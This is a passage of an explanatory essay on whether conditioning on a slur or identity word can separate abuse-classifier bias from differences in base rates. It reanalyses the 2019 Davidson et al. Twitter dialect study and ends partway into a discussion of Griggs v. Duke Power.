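# Can conditioning on a slur or identity word separate classifier bias from differences in base rates?

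## Why a gap in flag rates has more than one explanation

An abuse classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is abusive. Social media platforms, newspapers with comment sections and academic researchers use these classifiers because they have too much text for people to read. The classifier gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags every post that scores above a threshold that the operator sets. A group's flag rate is the share of its posts that the classifier flags.

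For most of the last decade the standard example was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text for "toxicity". Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Perspective's likely successors are language models that apply a written policy, such as Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audits both models.

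Checking a classifier requires judgements made independently of it, so developers have annotators read posts one at a time and label each as abusive or not. A group's abuse rate is the share of its posts that are actually abusive under the policy in force. Policies differ. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly includes racial slurs, while LlamaGuard's covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people, which a friendly use of a slur within the group it targets does not do. Developers can also use the labels to calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags.

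### Reading bias off a gap

Researchers have repeatedly found that classifiers flag some groups' posts more often than others', and many call the gap bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used open model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans, and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the others. Ghimire calls this "a clear systematic bias". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) presents similar gaps from 2019 under the heading "Dialect and identity are penalised".

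Ghimire's tweets had no abuse labels, so Ghimire calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 were harmless. Ghimire acknowledges this as a limitation. Under that assumption, every flag counts as a false positive, so the false positive rate equals the flag rate and can't show that the model made more mistakes on AAE.

A gap in flag rates may come from a biased classifier, but an accurate classifier would also produce one if one group posted more of what the policy forbids. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) describes a similar pattern in the policing of misinformation, based on 9,000 Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Within nine months, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The Trump group had also shared four times as many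 links to low-quality news sites, and the difference in sharing held up when politically balanced panels of laypeople rated the sites instead of fact-checkers. Mosleh and the other researchers argue that the suspensions are therefore not evidence for or against bias at Twitter.

With abuse classifiers, the difference in behaviour may be in how groups use a single word. A slur is a derogatory term for a social group. Members of the group sometimes use the word themselves to express solidarity or pride, which is called reclaimed use. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish camaraderie among members from pride in belonging. Members may therefore use a slur often but seldom abusively, while outsiders may use it rarely but mostly as an insult.

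An identity word, such as "gay" or "Muslim", names a social group and is not an insult in itself, but classifiers can still react to it. Toxic-bert gave a score of 0.68 to Ghimire's sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian". Only that word changed, so the difference has to come from the classifier. Real posts that mention different groups usually differ in most other ways too.

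### What goes into a flag rate

Pick a word. Every post either contains it or doesn't, and is either abusive or not, which makes four kinds of post. A group's flag rate is a sum over the four:

P(flag | group) = Σ P(word | group) × P(abuse | word, group) × P(flag | word, abuse, group)

Here "word" stands for present or absent and "abuse" for abusive or not, and the sum runs over all the combinations. The formula is ordinary bookkeeping with probabilities, so it holds for any classifier and any word. Its three ingredients are:

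- the word rate, P(word | group), which is the share of the group's posts that contain the word;
- the abuse rate given the word, P(abuse | word, group), which is the share of those posts that are abusive (with a matching figure for posts without the word);
- the classifier's response, P(flag | word, abuse, group), which is how often it flags posts of a given kind.

Only a difference in how the classifier responds to each group's posts is a fact about the classifier. Its response can depend on the group even if, like Perspective, it scores only the text, because two posts that share a slur can differ in all their other words. If one group's harmless posts contain more swearing, for example, or more spellings associated with abuse in the training data, the classifier may flag them more often.

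People who doubt that a gap shows bias usually say that it reflects "base rates", a phrase with several meanings. It can mean the word rate or the abuse rate given the word. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use it for a group's overall rate of the outcome, which here would be the overall abuse rate and so combines the other two. When Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, rule out a "base rate" artifact, they mean that Republicans are not overrepresented among the users of X. Readers therefore learn very little from "we controlled for base rates" unless the researcher names the rate.

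One proposed control is to condition on the word, which means to throw out every post that lacks it and compare the groups on what is left. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, did this with tweets. In the formula, the word rate drops out:

P(flag | word, group) = Σ P(abuse | word, group) × P(flag | word, abuse, group)

After conditioning on the word, the flag rate is a sum of two terms, one for abusive posts containing the word and one for harmless ones. This sum still combines the abuse rate among those posts with the classifier's response to them.

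The fairness literature has names for these comparisons, which *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) sets out for decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. Equal flag rates are "statistical parity". Equal flag rates among cases that share some legitimate factor, such as the number of prior convictions, are "conditional statistical parity". The word-only comparison tests for this, with the word taking the place of the convictions. Equal false positive rates are "predictive equality".

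### One slur, two classifiers

An invented example shows how misleading the word-only comparison can be. Groups A and B write 10,000 posts each. A slur appears in 300 of group A's posts, of which 30 are abusive and the rest are reclaimed use. It appears in 30 of group B's posts, of which 18 are abusive. For simplicity, assume that no post without the slur is abusive and that neither classifier flags any of those posts.

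One classifier is a keyword filter that flags every post containing the slur. The other is a perfect classifier that flags every abusive post and no others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Word rate | 3% | 0.3% |
| Abuse rate | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Abuse rate given the word | 10% | 60% |
| Keyword filter: flag rate | 3% | 0.3% |
| Keyword filter: flag rate given the word | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter: false positives | 270 | 12 |
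| Keyword filter: false positive rate | 2.7% | 0.12% |
| Perfect classifier: flag rate | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Perfect classifier: flag rate given the word | 10% | 60% |
| Perfect classifier: false positives | 0 | 0 |

The keyword filter flags group A's posts at ten times the rate of group B's, but among posts that contain the word, it flags 100% from both groups. An auditor who looked only at the second comparison would clear the filter, even though it wrongly flags 270 of group A's posts and 12 of group B's. Nine in ten flags on group A are mistakes, compared with four in ten on group B. The filter treats the word as abuse, and its mistakes fall mostly on group A because group A uses the word more often. Conditioning on the word removes this effect from the comparison, a kind of error statisticians call included-variable bias.

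The perfect classifier fails the same test. When the text contains the slur, it flags group B six times as often as group A, because people in group B who use the slur mostly use it as an insult, and the classifier flags the insults. An auditor might well mistake this difference for discrimination against group B.

So flag rates among posts with the word can be equal even when there is a serious problem, and they can differ when there is none. The tenfold difference in word rates is plausible, since the ratio was fifteen to one for one slur in the tweets that Davidson and colleagues studied.

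A sceptic could object that the keyword filter applies one rule to everybody, and that unequal false positive rates don't prove a double standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when two groups differ in how risky their members are, a single threshold will generally give them different error rates, a problem known as infra-marginality. A higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a stricter standard, or only that its base rate is higher. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives the example of professional thieves, who reoffend 90% of the time, and amateurs, who reoffend 10% of the time. If the same rule predicts that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will, the false positive rate is 53% in a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and 1% in a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs.

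The keyword filter has the same structure, with the slur in place of the profession, but the objection is weaker here. Nine in ten professionals reoffend, whereas only 48 of the 330 posts containing the slur, about 15%, are abusive. Flagging them all makes sense only for a moderator who thinks one missed insult is worse than about six wrongful flags. In this example, the perfect classifier also shows that the posts contain enough information to tell insults from reclaimed uses, so all 282 false positives were avoidable. Someone who reserves "bias" for double standards could call the filter's fault an avoidable error whose harm falls unevenly, but the word-only comparison would still miss it.

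Calculating how much of the gap the word "explains" doesn't help separate classifier bias from differences in base rates. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives a formula that multiplies the difference in word rates by the average of the two groups' flag rates given the word, and treats the rest of the raw gap as discrimination. For the keyword filter, the explained part is 2.7 percentage points × 100%, which is the whole gap, so none of it counts as discrimination. For the perfect classifier, the average of 10% and 60% is 35%, so the explained part is 0.945 points. This exceeds the raw gap of 0.12 points by 0.825 points, which the formula treats as apparent discrimination against group B, even though the classifier makes no errors.

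That figure depends on which flag rate is used to calculate it. Using group A's flag rate instead of the average leaves a remainder of 0.15 points, and using group B's leaves 1.5. Economists have the same problem when they split wage gaps by the Oaxaca-Blinder method. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) examines how the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion in that method. Someone must also first decide whether the word is a legitimate reason to flag a post. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends leaving that sort of decision to domain experts or law officers.

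### What would make the comparison valid

The word-only comparison needs one more assumption: among posts that contain the word, the same share is abusive in both groups. In symbols, P(abuse | word, A) = P(abuse | word, B). Call this common share a. Write t for the share of abusive posts with the word that the classifier flags, and f for the share of harmless ones. Each group's flag rate given the word is then a × t + (1 − a) × f, and the gap between the groups is

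a × (t_A − t_B) + (1 − a) × (f_A − f_B)

If this is not zero, then t or f must differ between the groups, so the classifier responds differently to posts of the same kind. People often want to draw this inference from a gap, and it is valid under the assumption. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*. Where labels are independent of group, any classifier with equal error rates also has equal flag rates, so unequal flag rates mean unequal error rates. Their groups are sets of sentences that mention different identities, but the algebra is the same for groups of authors.

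Assuming that a is equal in both groups is less helpful when the flag rates match, because differences in t and f can cancel. Suppose a is 10% in both groups. If the classifier catches 10% of group A's abusive posts and flags 20% of its harmless ones, group A's flag rate given the word is 19%. If it catches all of group B's abusive posts and flags 10% of its harmless ones, group B's rate is also 19%, even though harmless posts from group A are twice as likely to be flagged. The assumption also doesn't fix the comparison for the keyword filter. If only 3 of group B's 30 posts had been abusive, matching group A's 10%, the filter would still have flagged every post containing the word, and group A would still have had 270 false positives, compared with 27 for group B.

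For a reclaimed slur, the assumption that different groups use the word abusively at the same rate is close to the opposite of what one would expect, since reclamation is a difference between groups in how they usually use the word. The assumption may be nearer the truth for an identity word, but people who call themselves gay and people who are hostile to them probably don't use "gay" abusively at the same rate either.

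Testing the assumption requires labels for posts from both groups, and labels for posts containing slurs are unreliable. Chance and colleagues asked annotators to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If annotators also mistake one group's reclaimed use for abuse more often than another's, the error in the measured abuse rates will make the classifier look less biased than it is. Still, a researcher with labels good enough to test the assumption no longer needs it, because the same labels can be used to calculate each group's false positive rate directly.

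## Comparing only tweets that contain the same word: the 2019 Twitter study

Davidson and colleagues (2019) suspected that the public datasets used to train abuse classifiers were biased against African Americans. They trained a classifier on each of five datasets and ran all five classifiers on tweets by black-aligned and white-aligned users. Their first experiment compared flag rates on all tweets. Their second compared only tweets containing a particular word, because a gap in the first might just mean that black-aligned users write that word more often.

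### Five datasets and a simple classifier

| Dataset | Tweets | Classes | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | 16,849 | racism, sexism, neither | the two researchers |
| Waseem (2016) | 6,909 | racism, sexism, both, neither | feminist and anti-racism activists |
| Davidson (2017) | 24,783 | hate speech, offensive, neither | US crowdworkers |
| Golbeck (2017) | 20,360 | harassment, not harassment | the researchers |
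| Founta (2018) | 91,951 | hateful, abusive, spam, normal | crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela |

All five teams found some or all of their tweets by searching for keywords, which can over-represent the vocabulary of some communities. They gave annotators different instructions. Crowdworkers labeled the Davidson dataset, which Thomas Davidson built with another team, and were told to judge the whole tweet rather than any single word, however offensive. The two Waseem datasets contain little anti-black abuse. Most of their racist tweets are anti-Muslim, and "n\*gga" appears in only ten tweets across both. A single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the older one, according to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019).

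Davidson and colleagues used the same classifier each time, a logistic regression on a "bag of words" limited to 10,000 words and phrases. It gives a weight to each word and each phrase of up to three words, adds up the weights of those in a tweet, and turns the sum into a probability for each class. They chose a simple model because they expected any bias to come from the training data, and because more elaborate methods often start from word representations with their own biases. Sap and colleagues later trained neural networks on the Davidson and Founta datasets and also found large gaps between dialects, which fits that expectation.

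On tweets held back from training, the classifiers did well on the broad classes and badly on the narrow ones. Annotators had agreed with only 32% of the Davidson classifier's hate speech labels. The Golbeck classifier found 19% of the harassment. A model that adds up word weights has few ways to tell an insult from a friendly use of the same word, so it's good for testing what conditioning on a word reveals.

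### Sorting the tweets

Few Twitter users state their race, so Davidson and colleagues used a substitute from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues had collected 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million American users sent in 2013 with their location attached. They looked up the racial make-up of the census block group each tweet came from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged these figures over all of a user's tweets.

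They then fitted a statistical model with four lists of word frequencies, one each for white, black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The model treats each tweet as a mixture of the four lists. Fitting starts from the assumption that this mixture resembles the makeup of the author's neighbourhoods, then adjusts the mixtures and the lists together until they fit the words people wrote. A tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood can therefore get a low score for the black neighbourhood list if its words are rare in that list.

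The black list does reflect AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings based on AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and found that 30 were associated with the list. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets the model aligned with black neighbourhoods as in white-aligned ones.

Davidson and colleagues classed a user as black-aligned if the user's tweets averaged at least 80% on the black list and at most 10% on the Hispanic and Asian lists combined. They used the same rule for white-aligned users, with the white list in place of the black list. This gave them 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. They borrowed the word "aligned" from Blodgett and O'Connor, who hesitated in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) to call such collections AAE and Standard American English because the lists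 are only correlated with where people live.

### Results with and without the control

In the first experiment, the team drew 1,000 random tweets from each group and recorded the share that each classifier put in each class. They did this 1,000 times, and each reported rate is the average across samples. Drawing repeated samples from the same data is called bootstrapping.

The second experiment used smaller samples of 100 tweets, all containing one of two words. The word "n\*gga" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "b\*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. The team had also planned to test the "-er" spelling of the first word, but found only 61 black-aligned and 555 white-aligned tweets that contained it.

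Each cell in the table below gives the rate for black-aligned tweets, the rate for white-aligned tweets and, in brackets, the ratio of the two.

| Classifier and class | All tweets | Tweets with "n\*gga" | Tweets with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3%, 4.8% (1.7) | 14.7%, 10.0% (1.5) | 96.3%, 94.4% (1.02) |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3%, 1.2% (2.0) | 4.0%, 2.6% (1.6) | 34.9%, 29.0% (1.2) |
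| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9%, 1.9% (2.6) | 57.8%, 64.5% (0.90) | 1.7%, 1.5% (1.15) |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3%, 6.5% (2.7) | 41.8%, 34.7% (1.2) | 98.8%, 99.1% (1.00) |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2%, 2.3% (1.4) | 8.5%, 7.8% (1.1) | 9.9%, 9.1% (1.1) |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1%, 6.1% (1.8) | 91.2%, 93.0% (0.98) | 7.4%, 2.7% (2.7) |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8%, 8.0% (2.2) | 8.6%, 6.7% (1.3) | 92.5%, 96.8% (0.96) |

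Without the control, every ratio in the table is above 1. The table omits the only class with a ratio below 1, racism in the Waseem and Hovy classifier, which rarely assigned that label to either group. With the control, most ratios moved towards 1 and some fell below it. The exception is the Founta classifier's "hateful" class among tweets with "b\*tch", where the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.7.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the bias usually shrinks when the compared tweets contain the same word, but "tends to persist". They made 11 comparisons for each word, including those for the racism and spam classes. For each word, black-aligned tweets had a significantly higher rate in five comparisons and a significantly lower rate in two, and the other four showed no significant difference.

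The Davidson and Founta classifiers put each tweet in exactly one class, so the classes in those counts are not separate tests. If a classifier labels fewer tweets hate speech, it has to label more of them something else. Among tweets with "n\*gga", the Davidson classifier labelled 99.6% of the black-aligned ones and 99.2% of the white-aligned ones either hate speech or offensive. The Founta classifier labelled 99.8% and 99.7% either hateful or abusive. The totals for "b\*tch" are just as close to 100%.

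On these two words, two of the five classifiers behave almost exactly like the invented keyword filter in the previous section, flagging practically every tweet that contains the word, whoever wrote it. The reversal for hate speech and the increase for "offensive" therefore reflect the same shift from one label to the other. Black-aligned tweets with "n\*gga" were about seven percentage points less likely to be labeled hate speech and about seven points more likely to be labeled offensive. That difference would matter on a platform that bans people for hate speech and tolerates offensive language, but it is very little evidence about whether the classifier lets harmless tweets through.

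### The one ratio that grew

Other words in the tweets could explain the Founta result for "b\*tch", which looks like the best evidence that a classifier treats the same word differently depending on who uses it. Tweets that all contain "b\*tch" can still differ in their other words, including "n\*gga", and this classifier labels tweets containing "n\*gga" hateful more than nine times out of ten.

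Suppose the classifier labels 2.7% of tweets with "b\*tch" but not "n\*gga" as hateful in both groups, and 91% of tweets with both words. Then the whole gap would appear if about 5% of the black-aligned tweets with "b\*tch" also contained "n\*gga" and none of the white-aligned ones did. But "b\*tch" usually pushes this classifier towards "abusive", so it may label well under 91% of tweets with both words as hateful, and the overlap would then have to be larger. Davidson and colleagues didn't report how often the words occur together, but they wrote that differences in other keywords probably cause some of the remaining disparities.

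The same thing may explain an odd result in the first row of the table. The Waseem and Hovy classifier labeled 14.7% of black-aligned tweets with "n\*gga" sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned ones, although that word isn't a sexist insult. It labels around 95% of tweets with "b\*tch" sexist, so a modest difference in how often "b\*tch" appears alongside "n\*gga" could produce much of the gap.

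A researcher could test this by keeping only tweets that contain one of the words and not the other. But a third word could then raise the same problem, and each further restriction leaves fewer tweets. Davidson and colleagues thought that more innocuous features of black-aligned language might also have become associated with abuse in the training data. They didn't examine the classifiers' learned weights, so they couldn't identify these features.

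### When equal rates are not the fair result

Davidson and colleagues predicted that a fair classifier would flag white-aligned tweets containing "n\*gga" more often. They wrote, citing earlier work, that African Americans typically use the "-a" spelling innocuously, while use by white people is more likely to be hostile. If so, white-aligned tweets containing the word would have a higher abuse rate, and an accurate classifier would reproduce the difference. They had no reason to expect a racial difference in the use of "b\*tch", so equal flagging rates were the natural benchmark for that word, although nobody had checked whether the abuse rates were equal.

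If the prediction is right, the Davidson classifier's near-equal rates for "n\*gga", 99.6% and 99.2%, mean that it misses a difference it should have picked up, so they don't clear it of bias. The lower hate speech rate for black-aligned tweets, 57.8% against 64.5%, does go in the predicted direction, and the authors took it as a sign that the distinction between hate speech and offensive language "appears to hold up to scrutiny". But the prediction gives only the direction of the gap, not its size, and seven points could be far too small. More than half of the black-aligned tweets with the word were still classified as hate speech.

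Because the Davidson classifier flagged nearly all tweets containing "n\*gga" in both groups, we can conclude without any labels that its false positive rate among these tweets is close to 100% in both groups, unless almost none of them are harmless. It left only 0.4% of the black-aligned tweets unflagged. Even if all of those unflagged tweets are harmless, the classifier flags at least 96% of the harmless tweets if 10% of all black-aligned tweets with the word are harmless, and at least 99.2% if half are. For white-aligned tweets, 0.8% were unflagged, so the corresponding minimums are 92% and 98.4%. This reasoning works only because the flag rates are so high. If both had been 40%, we could have concluded almost nothing about false positives.

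Whether a use of the word counts as harmless depends on the policy. The Davidson dataset has an "offensive" class so that annotators don't have to label every use of a slur as hate speech. In 2018, Waseem and other researchers objected that it is problematic ever to consider "n\*gga" offensive, because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agreed that African Americans shouldn't be penalised for using the word, but asked what a platform should do when a white user directs it at a black user. A classifier that reads only the text can't always tell these situations apart. If a policy forbids everyone from using the word, it would be correct to flag nearly 100% of the tweets containing it in both groups.

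Conditioning works much better when the right answer is known. Blodgett and O'Connor used a control of this type to test programs that identify the language of a tweet. These programs do better on longer tweets, and the two groups' tweets differ in length, so Blodgett and O'Connor compared only tweets of similar length. Among tweets of up to five words, Twitter's own program recognised 73.7% of white-aligned tweets as English and 54.0% of black-aligned ones. Blodgett and O'Connor read hundreds of the tweets and concluded that nearly all the tweets in both groups were English. An accurate program would have scored close to 100% on both groups, so the 19.7-point gap is a difference in error rates. Davidson and colleagues could control for the word, but they didn't know the correct labels for their tweets.

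### How much of the overall gap the two words carry

We can also use the published rates to calculate how much of the gap in the first experiment comes from tweets containing each word. The contribution of those tweets to a group's overall flag rate is the share of the group's tweets that contain the word, multiplied by the share of those tweets that are flagged.

Counting both hate speech and offensive language as flags, the Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. For "n\*gga", the calculation is

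2.25% × 0.996 − 0.15% × 0.992 = 2.09 points

which is about 15% of the gap. For "b\*tch" it is roughly 1.7% − 0.5% = 1.2 points, or about 9%. The same method gives these figures for the other classifiers:

| Classifier and class | Overall gap in points | From tweets with "n\*gga" | From tweets with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: hate speech or offensive | 13.8 | 15% | 9% |
| Davidson: hate speech only | 3.0 | 40% | under 1% |
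| Founta: hateful or abusive | 14.8 | 14% | 8% |
| Founta: hateful only | 5.0 | 38% | 2% |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 3.5 | 9% | 33% |
| Golbeck: harassment | 0.9 | 20% | 14% |

Adding the two columns would count tweets with both words twice. The percentages for small gaps are rough because the published rates are rounded to a tenth of a point.

For the broad classes, most of the gap comes from tweets that don't contain "n\*gga". Among those tweets, the Davidson classifier flags about 20% of the black-aligned ones and 8% of the white-aligned ones. The second experiment examined only tweets that contain a chosen word, so it can't explain this part of the gap. Much of it may come from other swear words, real differences in abuse, or the classifier's reaction to AAE itself.

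In the narrow classes, by contrast, a word that appears in about one in 44 black-aligned tweets accounts for some 40% of the hate speech gap in both the Davidson and the Founta classifiers. Sap and colleagues found the same pattern in the human labels by excluding tweets with a given word instead of keeping only those tweets. In the Founta dataset, they measured the correlation between the "hateful" label and a tweet's AAE score from the dialect model of Blogett and colleagues. It fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they dropped all tweets with "n\*gga" or "n\*ggas". For the "abusive" label, the same exclusion raised the correlation from 0.355 to 0.376.

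Keeping only tweets that contain the word shows how the classifier treats those tweets, while dropping them shows whether the disparity depends on them. An auditor who wants to know how important a word is needs the second comparison or the multiplication above. Neither can divide the gap into bias and differences in base rates, because that requires abuse labels.

### What the significance tests measure

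Most of the differences in the study come with three stars, for a probability below 0.001, and some have enormous t values. A t value expresses a difference between two averages in units of its standard error. Davidson and colleagues calculated it from their 1,000 sampled rates per group, in effect as

t = √n × (p_black − p_white) / s

where n is the number of samples and s combines the spread of the sampled rates in the two groups. For the Davidson classifier's "offensive" class, the gap is 10.8 points and s should be about 1.4 points for samples of 1,000 tweets. The formula then gives a t of about 239, close to the published 243.

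But the researchers choose n, the number of bootstrap samples. Using 4,000 samples instead of 1,000 would have roughly doubled every t value without adding any tweets. White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, object to a similar practice in ecology, where researchers can make any difference significant by running a simulation more times. A bootstrap normally estimates how uncertain a figure is. Janitza et al. (2015), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, list variances, quantiles and confidence intervals among its uses.

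Among tweets containing "n\*gga", the Golbeck classifier labelled 8.5% of black-aligned and 7.8% of white-aligned tweets harassment. This difference has a t of 6.0 and three significance stars. The stars mean little here, because the difference is only about a fifth of the usual random variation between one sample of 100 tweets from each group.

The word rates imply that about 25,000 black-aligned and 22,000 white-aligned tweets contained "n\*gga". If those tweets were independent, the Golbeck gap would be nearly three standard errors, and the gap in the Davidson classifier's hate speech rate about fifteen. But many of the tweets come from the same users, so the real uncertainty is greater. The small gaps could easily be chance, though the large ones almost certainly aren't. Readers are better off judging the gaps by their size than by the significance stars.

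Some of the small rates have another problem. The Davidson classifier reportedly labeled 1.7% of black-aligned tweets with "b\*tch" as hate speech and 98.8% as offensive, which adds up to 100.5%. For white-aligned tweets the total is 100.6%. Rounding can't produce an excess that large. Most likely, each class's average left out the samples in which no tweet fell into that class, which can happen when a program counts only the classes that occur.

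Two other features of the results fit this explanation. The smallest share above zero that a sample of 100 can produce is 1%, and no rate in the second experiment is below 1.0%. In the first experiment, with samples of 1,000, none is below 0.1%. If the explanation is right, a true rate p would appear in the second experiment as about

p / (1 − (1 − p)^100)

Working backwards changes the 1.7% and 1.5% to about 1.2% and 0.9%, and both totals come to 100%. The ratio for hate speech given "b\*tch" rises from 1.15 to about 1.3, and the Founta classifier's ratio rises from 2.7 to about 3. The published ratios for the racism and spam classes are all close to 1, but these would be uninformative because both groups' rates are at the minimum whatever the true rates are. The correction barely changes the large rates, so the totals for "n\*gga" and the shares of the overall gap stay about the same.

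This remains an inference. The 2019 study's code would settle it, but the public repository for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes only that paper's data and code and links to the 2019 paper.

### Words on both sides of the comparison

The main weakness of the study, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledged, is that the tweets they tested had no labels for abuse or race. They wrote that they could not rule out that the results reflect real differences in how much abuse the two groups' tweets contain. Their second experiment addressed that possibility only roughly. Sap and colleagues dealt with the same problem by assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They noted that testing this assumption would take a deep understanding of each community's norms around profanity.

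Without information about race, the study relies on a dialect model that sorts users partly by the words they write. Blodgett and colleagues list "bxtch", a spelling of one of the two test words, among those most typical of the black list. Sap and colleagues ran single words through the model and found that it strongly associates "n\*gga" with AAE. Users who write that word often are therefore more likely to be placed in the black-aligned group, which raises the word's rate in that group. This circularity may account for some of the fifteen-to-one difference in word rates. Davidson and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model may amplify the disparities. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) makes the general objection that when researchers infer race or age from the text, the grouping is no longer independent of the classifier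 they are testing.

The circularity is weaker here than in some later work because Davidson and colleagues averaged over all of a user's tweets, so one slur doesn't move a user from one group to the other. Sap and colleagues scored tweets one at a time, so a slur in a short tweet can strongly influence which group that tweet falls into.

Conditioning on the word doesn't remove the problem. A white user who writes "n\*gga" along with many other words from the black-aligned word list may fail the 80% rule and be excluded from the white-aligned group. The white-aligned tweets containing the word therefore come disproportionately from people whose other vocabulary is least like AAE. As a result, the other words in the two sets of tweets differ more than they would between actual black and white users of the word, and the classifier can use only those other words to distinguish the tweets.

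A check with self-reported race suggests that the overall gap is not just a product of the dialect model. Sap and colleagues applied their classifiers to 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave an average probability of "offensive" of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white participants, a ratio of about 1.5. When the dialect model assigned the groups, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio may be lower with self-reported race because the circularity inflates the dialect-based gap, or equally because many African Americans seldom tweet in AAE and so would be less affected by a classifier that penalises the dialect. These tweets had no abuse labels either, so the check addresses only the grouping.

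The labels used to train the classifiers also show a gap. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) applied the same dialect model to the Founta dataset and found that tweets with African American language features were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labelled "abusive". They called their evidence associational and recommended experiments in which researchers change the language of a tweet and observe the effect. Such experiments avoid the circularity because the researcher decides which version contains the word. Davidson himself used randomised posts in 2025 to test language models.

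### Topics in place of single words

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, tried to avoid comparing tweets by one chosen word at a time. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. The "structural" version also lets those proportions vary with other facts about the text. They used whether annotators had labelled the tweet abusive or hateful (merged into one class) and the dialect model's estimate of the probability that the tweet was in AAE.

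They fitted 30 topics to 75,023 tweets from the Founta dataset, of which 32% were labelled abusive or hateful. Most topics, such as sports, food and religion, had little to do with either dialect or abuse. The two that stood out consisted largely of swearing. The first contained "\*ss", "b\*tch" and "n\*gga", and became more common as the probability that a tweet was in AAE rose, especially among tweets labelled abusive. For an abusive tweet with an 80% probability of being in AAE, the predicted share of text from this topic was more than half. The second mixed other swear words with references to pornography. It was almost absent from tweets labelled normal, and among those labelled abusive it became less common as the probability of AAE rose.

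The two authors also read the tweets with the highest share of each topic. The second topic included personal attacks, such as a wish to kill someone. The first included casual remarks full of swearing, such as a complaint about Mississippi from someone who still wanted to be there, and the authors doubted that the examples they quoted were meant to abuse anyone. They also found a racist imitation of AAE built around "n\*gga". The dialect model cannot distinguish such a parody from real AAE.

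This analysis considers human labels and dialect together, which the 2019 study did not. It also makes the explanation for the Founta classifier's ratio of 2.7 more plausible, because "b\*tch" and "n\*gga" ended up in the same topic. But the analysis does not work as a control, because it estimates how much of a topic to expect in a tweet, given the tweet's label and dialect. Testing whether annotators treat the dialects differently would require estimating how often they label tweets from the same topic abusive in each dialect. Davidson and Bhattacharya also warn that the dialect model may rely on the same cues as the annotators, which would strengthen the association between AAE and abuse.

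Even the reverse calculation would depend on which differences we treat as justified by topic. If annotators penalise AAE speakers mainly for using "\*ss", "b\*tch" and "n\*gga", comparing only tweets rich in those words would hide most of the penalty.

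## When the control hides the bias: the Griggs diploma rule and New York police stops

Discrimination researchers knew that a control can hide a penalty long before anyone built abuse classifiers. Their standard example is a rule the Duke Power Company introduced in 1955, which required a high school diploma for promotion and shut out most of its black employees. An appeals court accepted the rule because it saw no discriminatory purpose, according to the case summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school. But under the Supreme Court's opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, an employer must show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job. The Court held that the rule was illegal, whatever the company had intended,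 because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

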